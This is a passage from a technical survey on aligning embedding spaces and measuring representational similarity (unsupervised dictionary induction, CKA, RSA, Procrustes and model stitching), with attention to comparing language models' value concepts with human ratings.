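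The refinement step uses the rough map to find anchors. MUSE takes the most frequent words, keeps the pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour under CSLS, and fits a Procrustes map to them. From English to Spanish, refinement raised precision at 1 from 75.7% after adversarial training to 81.7%, slightly above the score of the Procrustes map fitted to 5,000 words with known translations. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) notes that the adversarial step assumes the spaces are approximately isomorphic and that the refinement relies on frequent words as dependable anchors. A model's concept directions have no obvious equivalent of word frequency.

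Without a dictionary, it is also hard to know which training run to keep. Conneau and colleagues used the map to translate 10,000 frequent words, then averaged the cosine similarity between each mapped word and its proposed translation. In their experiments, this score correlated with the true accuracy.

VecMap makes its first guess by listing each word's similarities to all the other words in its own language. It sorts each list by size, so that the order of the vocabulary no longer matters, and then looks for words in the two languages with similar lists. In the three-concept example, the sorted distances are (3, 4) for both q and honesty, (3, 5) for both p and loyalty, and (4, 5) for both r and fairness. This signal is weak on real data. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) reports that only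 0.52% of the resulting English–Italian dictionary was correct.

VecMap improves on this with a self-learning loop that fits an orthogonal map to the current dictionary, uses the map to build a new dictionary from nearest neighbours, and repeats. An earlier version of the loop could start from as few as 25 correct pairs but got stuck when the initial dictionary was worse. VecMap therefore starts by ignoring a random selection of about 90% of the similarities, chosen afresh each time it builds a dictionary, and keeps more of them whenever progress stalls. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) describes this as a form of dropout that lets the search try more word pairs and escape poor local optima.

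The randomness helps on harder data. Wikipedia embeddings are unusually easy to align, so Artetxe and colleagues also used embeddings from text that differs more between languages. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 5%. For English and Finnish, all ten VecMap runs succeeded and none of the ten MUSE runs did. Even for English and Italian, the released MUSE code succeeded in only three of ten runs. The table gives precision at 1, in per cent. The Finnish figures for MUSE and VecMap are the best of ten runs.

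| Method | English–Spanish, Wikipedia | English–Russian, Wikipedia | English–Finnish, other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes with 5,000 known words | 81.4 | 51.7 | – |
| MUSE | 81.7 | 44.0 | 1.6 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes, refined | 82.8 | 43.7 | – |
| GWOT | 81.7 | 45.1 | 18.3 |
| VecMap | – | – | 33.5 |

The dictionary doesn't improve the score for Spanish, but it adds six to eight points for Russian. For Finnish, only some methods find a usable map.

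### Translating between text encoders

Most words have a translation, so the vocabularies of two languages contain matching pairs even when none are known in advance. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a case without such pairs. They gave their method, vec2vec, a million vectors from each of two text encoders, which are models that turn a whole passage into one vector. The two sets of vectors came from entirely different passages.

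In vec2vec, small neural networks map vectors from both encoders into a shared space and back out. Training combines discriminators like the one in MUSE with three penalties. The first penalizes changes to a vector when it is mapped into the shared space and back. The second, the round-trip penalty, does the same for translation into the other encoder's space and back. The third penalizes changes in the similarities between passages after translation. For one pair of encoders, removing either the round-trip penalty or the similarity penalty cut accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00.

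The test takes the vector of an unseen passage from one encoder, translates it, and checks whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other space comes from the same passage. Translating from the Granite encoder to the GTR encoder, vec2vec had a top-1 accuracy of 0.99. An optimal-transport baseline scored 0.00, even though it saw the candidates in advance. Across the fourteen translations between encoders with different base networks, vec2vec scored between 0.82 and 1.00, while the baseline always scored 0.00. Translating between encoders with the same base network was much easier, and the baseline also scored 1.00 there.

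All these encoders learned from human-written text, so the result is only indirect evidence about a person's concepts. Accuracy was lower, between 0.00 and 0.72, for translations to and from CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images. The method also needs a lot of data. Accuracy for one pair was 0.81 with 50,000 vectors from one of the encoders, but 0.01 with 10,000. No group of participants could rate that many value concepts. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

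*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that much of this machinery is unnecessary by replacing it with a linear map. The method sorts each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the cluster centres by quadratic assignment, which is manageable with so few items. It repeats this 30 times to average out bad matches, uses the matched centres as anchors for relative representations, and pairs each vector with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other encoder's space. It then fits the map with Procrustes and refines it. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for every pair of text encoders, and the occasional failed run still reached about 90%. A run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec.

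Dar credits the success to landmarks that are stable and few enough to match well. This is encouraging for value concepts, which are also few. But the clusters were averages over about 26,000 passages per encoder, so they were probably much less noisy than a single concept direction or a handful of human ratings.

### Matching images with words

Vision models are a better stand-in for a mind that did not learn from text. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested whether distances alone could match classes of images with their names. For each class, such as cats or airplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs and a language model's vectors over several phrases containing the name. They then searched for the matching with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein objective.

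Ten classes are few enough to check every possible matching. The matching rate is the share of items paired with their true counterpart, and for most vision models it was above the 10% expected by chance. The best model, DINOv2, reached 80% on one set of images and 100% on another, with a different language model for each. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so captions cannot explain its agreement with a language model.

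The experiment also shows that a solver can settle in a local minimum where most matches are wrong. On a ten-class problem where the best possible matching was fully correct, an optimal-transport solver matched 33.5% of classes correctly on average, and another fast approximate method matched 38.0%. Neither found the optimum. The approximate method reduced the objective being minimized from 1.81 for random matchings to 0.55, not far from the minimum of 0.32, but still got most classes wrong. A low objective is therefore poor evidence for a match unless the researcher can show that no lower one is possible. The solver that Schnaus and colleagues developed can prove this for some problems with up to 40 items, a realistic size for a list of values, but its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of items.

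With more than ten classes, matching worked only for some sets of classes. Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairs to select sets on which the vision and language models agreed well, which a researcher looking for the pairs cannot do. The team also expects blind matching to fail for abstract concepts, such as freedom of speech, that appear in only one of the two media. Many value concepts are abstract in this way.

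### Pooling encoders before the search

The most reliable unsupervised results so far come from ConsensusAlign, which Yin, Mao and colleagues published in *From Pairwise to Collective* in November 2026. They paired seven versions of vision encoders with three text encoders and ran all 21 pairs with five random seeds each. The data came from COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. They fitted the maps on one half of the photographs and the captions of the other half, so no photograph had its own caption in the fitting data.

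Their error measure is the fraction of captions that a map ranks above a photograph's true caption. It is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for a random one, and they counted anything above 0.05 as a failure. Wasserstein Procrustes, run on each pair separately, failed in 68 of 105 cases. VecMap, MUSE and vec2vec failed in all 105, and mini-vec2vec in 102. The methods that did well on languages and text encoders mostly failed between images and text. Keeping the best of four shorter Wasserstein Procrustes fits only reduced that method's failures to 65.

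ConsensusAlign uses a kind of pairing that costs nothing. Nobody knows which photograph goes with which caption, but every vision encoder has processed the same photographs, and every text encoder the same captions. The method joins the vectors that all the vision encoders give to a photograph into one long vector and compresses the result to 768 dimensions. It pools the text encoders in the same way. Wasserstein Procrustes then searches for a single orthogonal map C, the bridge, between the two pooled spaces. Ordinary Procrustes fits connect each encoder to its own pool, and the map from vision encoder v to text encoder t is

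W = Q_v C R_tᵀ,

where Q_v takes v into the image pool and R_tᵀ leads from the text pool back to t. Only C requires a search without known pairs.

After pooling, none of the 105 cases failed, and the mean error fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099, compared with 0.0036 for a map fitted on the true pairs. When the maps were used to classify images by comparing them with class names, pooling raised average accuracy on ten datasets from 10.9% to 19.6%, compared with 24.7% with true pairs. Pooling seems to work by averaging away the peculiarities of individual encoders, since the two pooled spaces resembled each other more closely than any single vision encoder resembled a text encoder.

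The same method could apply to models and people. Several language models can read the same texts and several people can rate the same items, so a researcher could pool each side before looking for a map between them. Yin and colleagues did not try this, and their fits used about 41,000 photographs and as many captions. New pooled fits failed on two of three smaller collections, which had 8,000 to 20,000 images each before splitting, although the map learned from COCO still worked there.

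### Checking a map without known pairs

Without known pairs, a researcher can measure the objective but not the map's accuracy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that the objective and accuracy tracked each other closely during their translation runs. Yin and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the Wasserstein Procrustes objective, which is the average similarity of the matched items, can be high even when the matches are wrong.

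They compared each failed map with the pooled map that ConsensusAlign produced for the same two encoders. Among 48 failures that were still better than chance, the pooled map scored higher on the objective in 44, so the search had missed a better solution. Among 17 failures close to chance, the pooled map scored higher in only 2. In the other 15, the failed map scored higher, so a longer search would not have helped.

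Their alternative is to test whether independently fitted maps agree. To check a map between one vision encoder and one text encoder, they fit separate maps for the 12 pairs that include neither of them. They average the similarity scores from these maps, use the averages to match photographs with captions, and count how often the map being checked makes the same match. Maps can fail in many different ways, so a wrong map seldom agrees with the others by accident. In a test on 161 maps, 124 of which had failed, a randomly chosen good map had a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen bad one 97.4% of the time. The objective picked out the good map 87.3% of the time.

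Agreement ranks maps well, but choosing a cutoff for accepting a map is harder. A cutoff set using true COCO pairs separated good maps from bad ones between English and Chinese sentences, but it rejected 13 of 20 good maps on another image collection. Someone comparing a model with people would have no true pairs to set the cutoff with.

Pooling did not help with radiology images and their captions or with molecules and their descriptions, where both the separate and the pooled fits stayed near chance. These maps again scored better on the objective than the maps fitted on true pairs. Their agreement scores were close to those of random matchings, so the check did at least detect the failures.

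## What do similarity scores such as CKA tell us?

When the pairs are known, a researcher who only wants to measure how similar two spaces are can calculate a score without fitting a map. Suppose a model and a group of people have responded to the same n stories. The model's vectors form the rows of a matrix X, and the human vectors form the rows of Y in the same order, with each column's average subtracted. Even if X has 4,000 columns and Y has ten, each system's table of relations among the stories is n × n.

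Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, correlates the two systems' dissimilarity matrices:

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(D_X, D_Y),

where the correlation ρ runs over the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items. Most researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. As *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes, this makes RSA sensitive only to the order of the distances and not to their sizes. That suits human judgments, because nobody has to assume that people's ratings and a model's distances share a scale.

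Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses dot products instead of distances. Its usual form, linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the double bars again mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of XXᵀ times YYᵀ, entry by entry, and these two matrices hold the dot products between every two items in each system. It is large when the same pairs of items have large dot products in both. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

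*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) cites a proof that CKA and RSA are equivalent once RSA includes an extra centering step. Without that step, the two scores can differ widely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two spaces can have all their distances in the same order, which gives a perfect score on the rank version of RSA, and still have a CKA close to zero.

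### From canonical correlations to CKA

CKA was a response to scores based on canonical correlation analysis, or CCA. CCA finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of the squared correlations can serve as a score. SVCCA, from 2017, first discards the directions along which each space varies least, often keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. PWCCA, from 2018, keeps all directions but gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the first space.

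CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some dimensions and shrinks others. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this is too permissive when a space has at least as many dimensions as there are items. An invertible linear map can then turn almost any arrangement of the items into any other, so every score that is unchanged by such maps gives all these arrangements the same value. A model with 4,000 dimensions and 100 stories easily meets this condition.

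Kornblith and colleagues also argued that stretching carries information, because networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. They therefore proposed CKA, which is unaffected by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling but changes with stretching. CCA gives every direction equal weight, whereas CKA weights each pair of directions, one from each space, by the product of their variances.

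One test used ten copies of an image network, trained from different random starts, to see how often each score could match a layer to the same layer in another copy. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. All the scores did reasonably well on a transformer, the architecture behind language models, so the gap was specific to that kind of image network.

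### Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap

The orthogonal Procrustes problem also yields a score, namely the error that remains after the best rotation or reflection:

d(X, Y) = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σᵢ σᵢ,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY, as in the derivation of the map. If the researcher first scales both matrices to size 1, the distance runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2.

Neighbour-overlap scores depend only on which items lie close together. For each item, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each space and divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. The average of this ratio over all items is the Jaccard score. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid, CKNNA, that computes CKA using only the pairs of items that are near neighbours in both spaces.

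The table lists the changes to one space that leave each score as it was.

| Score | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| RSA, Euclidean distances and ranks | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes, both spaces scaled to size 1 | yes | yes | no |
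| Neighbour overlap, Euclidean distances | yes | yes | no |

The right score depends on the question. Suppose harm and unfairness vary independently across the stories. People spread the stories equally along both, but the model spreads them three times as far along harm. CCA is 1 because the model contains both distinctions, while CKA is 0.78 because the model gives harm more weight. CCA is therefore better for testing whether the model can tell unfair acts from fair ones, and CKA is better for testing whether it organises acts as people do.

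### A missing distinction that CKA barely registers

Suppose the stories are about a kept promise, a fair split, a broken promise and a rigged split. People place them at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate separates good acts from bad ones, and the second separates honesty from fairness. The model has the last two stories swapped, with the broken promise at (−10, −1) and the rigged split at (−10, 1). Its second coordinate is then (1, −1, −1, 1) across the four stories, which has a correlation of zero with the human (1, −1, 1, −1). No direction in the model's space tracks the difference between honesty and fairness. For CKA,

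XᵀX = YᵀY = [[400, 0], [0, 4]], YᵀX = [[400, 0], [0, 0]],

CKA = 400² / (400² + 4²) = 160,000 / 160,016 = 0.9999.

The whole numerator comes from the split between good and bad acts. Perfect agreement on the second coordinate would have added only 16. The other scores vary widely on the same four points.

| Score | Value here | Value for identical spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 1 |
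| RSA, ordinary correlation | 0.99995 | 1 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.50 | 1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.50 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, spaces scaled to size 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, one neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, two neighbours | 0.33 | 1 |

The rank version of RSA drops to 0.50 because it gives the difference between distances of 20 and 20.1 as much weight as the difference between 2 and 20. That helps here, but if the small difference were noise in people's ratings, the drop would only reflect that noise. CCA has the same weakness, since it gives a noisy direction as much weight as a clear one.

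A study of values can easily run into this problem. If the items range from kindness to torture, nearly all the variance may be between good and bad items, and a high CKA may show little more than that the model can distinguish good from bad.

### Do the scores track what networks do?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether similarity scores change when a network loses an ability and stay steady when it does not. They removed principal components (directions ordered by variance) from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those of lowest variance. They then tested how well a simple classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews using what remained. They called a change detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from different random seeds.

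CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance reached it with about 85% of the components deleted and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%. But PWCCA was too sensitive to random seeds. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT networks trained with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

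Ding and colleagues then correlated each score with differences in accuracy on a range of tasks. Averaged over the language tests, the rank correlations were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. On a test of numerical reasoning unlike the training data, none exceeded 0.13. This matters to anyone worried about how a model's values will hold up in unfamiliar situations, because the scores came from ordinary inputs and were almost unrelated to behaviour on these unusual ones.

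CKA can also fall sharply when nothing useful has changed, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They proved that if two sets of points start out identical and some of the points in one set are moved far enough away, CKA falls towards a limit that is usually small. Moving a single point among tens of thousands is enough. Such a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it. In one experiment, the researchers moved some of an image network's activations without disturbing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy.

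Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy started at 85.9% and was 85.5% after they made all the layers look similar by CKA, and 85.4% after they made them look different. They could also make the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a sword. Such shifts need not arise in ordinary use, so they did not conclude that CKA is useless. They urged particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as is often the case for an outside auditor. A developer who trained a model to score well against human data could presumably raise its CKA in the same way without making its judgments more human.

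### Too few items and too many dimensions

Studies of values are also prone to a statistical bias, because they have few items and models have many dimensions. For two matrices of unrelated random numbers with N items and P₁ and P₂ dimensions, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the approximation

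CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N + 1)P₁)(P₂² + (N + 1)P₂)).

With 100 concepts and two models of 4,000 dimensions each, the CKA expected by chance is 0.98. With one such model and ten human rating scales, it is about 0.30, so a CKA of 0.30 between a model and people could be due to chance alone.

The inflation comes from each item's dot product with itself, which is large in both systems whatever the items are. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this and can go below zero. Murphy and colleagues compared both versions on two image networks and brain recordings from people looking at pictures. When they shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for functional MRI and not at all for magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. With the correct order, it showed a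 small positive similarity for functional MRI and none for magnetoencephalography. Shuffling is an easy control that any study of values could include, and it matters for claims that models converge on shared representations.

Conversely, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can make their CKA very low. A stable score can also require a lot of data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models stabilised with about 10,000 images, and a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000, both far more than the number of items in any list of human values.

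### Recent benchmarks

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of scores, evaluates 24 measures on 14 network architectures using six tests. Three of the tests check whether a score rates networks trained the same way as more alike than networks trained differently. No measure was best in every case. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The little-used Jaccard score did best in vision, and Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

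In one test that bears directly on values, Klabunde and colleagues gave some networks a shortcut in their training data, a feature that revealed the right answer, so that groups of networks with similar tasks came to rely on different features. In an example with an image network, CKA and several other scores separated the groups perfectly. In the BERT example, CKA scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, and no measure scored above 0.64. Two language models that reach their judgments for different reasons might therefore get similarity scores as high as two that share the same reasons.

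The near-perfect layer-matching result that made CKA popular does not carry over to every architecture. *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2025) repeated the test on newer networks. CKA identified the right layer 96% of the time in a convolutional image network, but only 35% of the time in a vision transformer. The corresponding figures for Procrustes distance were 19% and 18%.

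Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, argue that the choice of score matters less than the choice of items. They used vowels because acoustics independently shows how vowels should be arranged, based on the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. They compared this arrangement with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the representations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. Without the untrained and image-based controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

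The researchers then varied which English vowels they compared. With five vowel categories, results from two random selections differed by 0.146 on average, more than the 0.0545 difference they were trying to measure between trained speech models and simple acoustic features. Using more categories made no measurable difference to the average result, but with only five, the rankings of trained models from two selections had a correlation of just 0.31. Merging 28 English categories into 12 raised every score, with the largest increases for the weakest models.

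Comparing values involves the same decisions as comparing vowels. A researcher has to choose which values to include and whether, for example, honesty and loyalty are one category or two. Values, however, lack an independent standard like the acoustic one for vowels, so it would be harder to tell when a choice had produced a wrong answer. Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every category in the comparison, since no summary they tried could replace the full list.

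### Why a score does not name a counterpart

A model can have a concept and still get a low similarity score. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that two representations can be equally useful for a task but keep different information about the input, because each may discard different details that the task does not require. For example, a model could distinguish fair from unfair acts as well as people do and still score poorly because it also stores grammar and writing style, which the human ratings leave out. Almudévar and Ortega also show that similarity depends on how flexible the map between the representations is allowed to be.

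A high score doesn't show which direction in the model corresponds to a given human concept. It summarises the relations among all the chosen items in one number, and the formula has no separate term for a concept direction. A researcher could compare a single row from each dissimilarity matrix to see whether fairness relates to the other values in the same way in both systems, but only if they already know which of the model's rows represents fairness.

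All of these scores also need known pairs. With thirty unlabelled directions and thirty human values, CKA cannot be computed until someone pairs them. Searching for the pairing with the highest CKA is the matching problem again, and CKA may be a poor guide to the correct pairing. In the four-story example, matching each story with itself is correct and scores 0.9999, but a wrong pairing that swaps the broken promise and the rigged split scores 1.

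## What does it show when two models can be stitched together?

CKA and similar scores compare two networks' activations but don't measure how the rest of each network uses them. Model stitching tests this directly by using a trained connector to join part of one network to part of the other. When the combined network works, many researchers take it as a sign that the two networks learned the same things.

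### Building a stitched network

Call the first network the sender and the second the receiver. The researcher freezes both, so that none of their weights can change, and cuts each at a chosen layer. The sender's early layers f turn an input x into activations f(x), and the receiver's later layers r turn activations into an answer. The connector s is usually an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix M and adds a fixed vector b:

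s(z) = zM + b.

The stitched network computes r(s(f(x))), and only M and b are trainable. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's own error. If the receiver misclassifies 5% of images and the stitched network misclassifies 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

There are two ways to fit the connector. Direct matching minimises

Σ ‖s(f(x)) − g(x)‖²,

where g(x) is the activation that the receiver's own early layers produce for the same input. Every input then serves as an anchor pair, and restricting s to rotations and reflections gives the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Task-loss matching ignores g(x). It adjusts M and b until the stitched network gives the right answers, so the connector may deliver any activations that have this effect.

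A powerful connector could learn the task by itself, which would make the test meaningless. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) checked for this by using an untrained network with random weights as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the paper's simple connectors could not make up for an untrained sender. Retraining all of the receiver's later layers allowed so much freedom that the test could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

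### The optimistic reading

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), where they asked whether different representations of images capture the same information. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, a network for recognising objects.

Bansal and her co-authors contrasted two extreme scenarios: "snowflakes", in which every trained network has its own incompatible representations, and "Anna Karenina", in which all successful networks learn roughly the same ones. The second name comes from Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. Their results favoured the second scenario. Image networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at every layer with at most 3 points of extra error. Stitching networks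 trained with labels to networks trained without them added at most 5 points. In one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, although stitching never added more than 3 points of error.

Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching ignores irrelevant differences better than CKA does, because a connector can discard noise that lowers CKA. Stitching also has a direction, so it can show that one representation is better than another. When a sender trained on 25,000 images was stitched to a receiver trained on 10,000, the stitched network did better than the receiver alone.

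Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). With task-loss matching, stitched pairs of one standard image network kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and the worst stitch kept 80%. Direct matching did clearly worse, with accuracy collapsing at several layers. This suggests that the task-trained connectors succeeded partly by some means other than reproducing the receiver's activations.

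### Activations the receiver never produces

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that a late layer of one network could often be stitched into a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. This is odd if stitching measures similarity, because early and late layers normally compute different things. They suspected that the connectors were producing unusual activations that happened to lead to the right answers.

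Balogh and Jelasity tested this by stitching networks to themselves. Any reasonable measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself, but task-loss matching did so for only 64% of layers in a convolutional network and 24% in a vision transformer. Direct matching always did. They also trained detectors to distinguish the connectors' output from the receiver's normal activations. With task-loss matching, the detectors usually separated the two almost perfectly, even when the stitched network classified images well. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its output looked normal.

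These results make task-loss matching a poor way to show that two representations are alike. Balogh and Jelasity still consider it useful for showing that they differ, since even a connector with this much freedom may fail. But a stitch may also fail because training did not find a good connector.

### Stitching colour to shape and photographs to birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built pairs of networks that relied on different information. In their images of handwritten digits, each digit had its own background colour, so either shape or colour identified the digit. The receiver was trained on digits with random backgrounds and could rely only on shape. One sender had learned to classify the colours and ignore the digits, and another was trained only on plain coloured squares. Stitching either sender into the receiver produced a network more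 accurate than the receiver alone.

The first sender might have passed on some information about shape, so the next experiment removed shape altogether. The sender was trained only on plain colours, the receiver only on grey digits, and the images used to train and test the connector contained no digits. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer tested, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own task, so by the usual standard the two networks were fully compatible.

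The researchers then replaced the sender's activations with synthetic ones. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. These could also be stitched into the digit classifier.

Larger networks gave more mixed results. The table shows the percentage of first guesses that were correct. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and Stylized ImageNet is a version where texture doesn't help, so a network has to rely on shape. The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

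| Sender | Receiver | Cut before the first block | Cut before the final classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong, ten species | 15.4 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 4.8 | 100 | 76.1 |

Stitching mostly failed when the cut was at an early layer, and it failed at every cut when the sender was the Stylized ImageNet network, probably because that network was weak at its own task. But the final layer of a birdsong classifier could sort photographs into ten classes after the connector had assigned each class to a species.

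Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked largely because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters. The receiver's later layers divide their input space into regions, one for each answer, and the connector only has to move each cluster into the right region. An affine map can send ten cluster centres in general position to any ten targets, whatever the clusters represent, provided the sender's space has at least nine dimensions. In another experiment, the researchers stitched a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so the connector had to move sevens into the region for eights. This also worked, especially at later layers. Accuracy fell when the researchers added enough noise to the random clusters to make them overlap.

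The same thing could happen with value concepts. Suppose the unfair acts in a set of stories are exactly the illegal ones. A model that represents only legality sorts the stories into the same two groups as a model that represents fairness, so a connector can join the two models and the stitched network will judge every story correctly. Only a story about an act that is legal but unfair, or illegal but fair, would reveal the difference.

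### Two stricter tests

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) adds a test of which input differences are missing from the sender's representations. For example, a network that uses only colour represents a red 3 and a red 8 in the same way, while a network that uses shape does not. Ordinary stitching can miss this difference if colour and shape always go together in the data.

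Their method starts with random noise and adjusts it until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for a real image. It does this for every training image, then trains the connector on the artificial images, using the receiver's responses to them as the target. If the receiver also responds to each artificial image as it does to the original, the connector learns a mapping that works on ordinary images. If not, the connector learns the wrong mapping, and the stitched network stops agreeing with the receiver on ordinary images. The targets must come from the receiver because training on the correct labels would hide the disagreement.

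Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched several senders into one image classifier. One sender had learned to rely on a coloured pixel that revealed the class. Under ordinary stitching, this sender appeared highly similar to the receiver at deep layers, but under the new test, their agreement quickly fell to chance. Agreement fell less for a sender that differed from the receiver only in its random starting weights. This is the pattern one would hope for, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no independent standard of similarity to check it against. They also tested only image classifiers. The method would be harder to apply to language models, because text consists of separate tokens that cannot be adjusted by small amounts.

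Almudévar and Ortega argue that functional similarity requires a good connector in each direction. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations and Y the correct answer to a task. Their definition is

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

where the first term is the information about the answer that Z₂ adds for someone who already has Z₁, and the second term is the reverse. A good connector from Z₁ to Z₂ shows only that the first term is zero. For example, the input to a network's layer can always be turned into its output, since the layer itself does this, but the layer may have discarded information that no connector can restore. In practice, connectors have limited power, so the paper replaces information in general with information that a given family of connectors can use. It scores each direction by the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's, and takes the lower score. Across 12,459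 comparisons between layers of image networks, the two directions often gave very different results.

Stitching in both directions would reveal when a sender contains everything the receiver needs along with much else, but it could still miss the difference between the colour and shape networks. When colour and shape always go together, each gives complete information about the answer, so the two representations meet the definition for that task. Smith and colleagues found that the shape network could be stitched into the colour network at some layers.

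The choice of task therefore matters. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations that are functionally similar for a detailed task are also functionally similar for any coarser version of it, but the reverse does not hold. Two models might be interchangeable for separating good acts from bad ones and still differ on whether a bad act is dishonest or unfair. A study of values would have to use the more detailed task when stitching models together.

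### Carrying features between language models

The same kind of connector can carry a single direction from one model to another, which is closer to finding a counterpart. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They used direct matching, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

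The stitched models were usually limited by the smaller model. Joining the early layers of GPT-2 small to the later layers of GPT-2 medium gave a next-token prediction loss of 3.08, close to the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. Joining the early layers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to the later layers of a 9-billion-parameter one gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone.

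Chen and colleagues then used the maps to transfer three kinds of object. The first was a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A transferred autoencoder left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained in the larger Gemma model, but it was a good starting point for further training. In a pair of small Pythia models, training that started from a transferred autoencoder needed 30% to 50% less computation to reach high accuracy.

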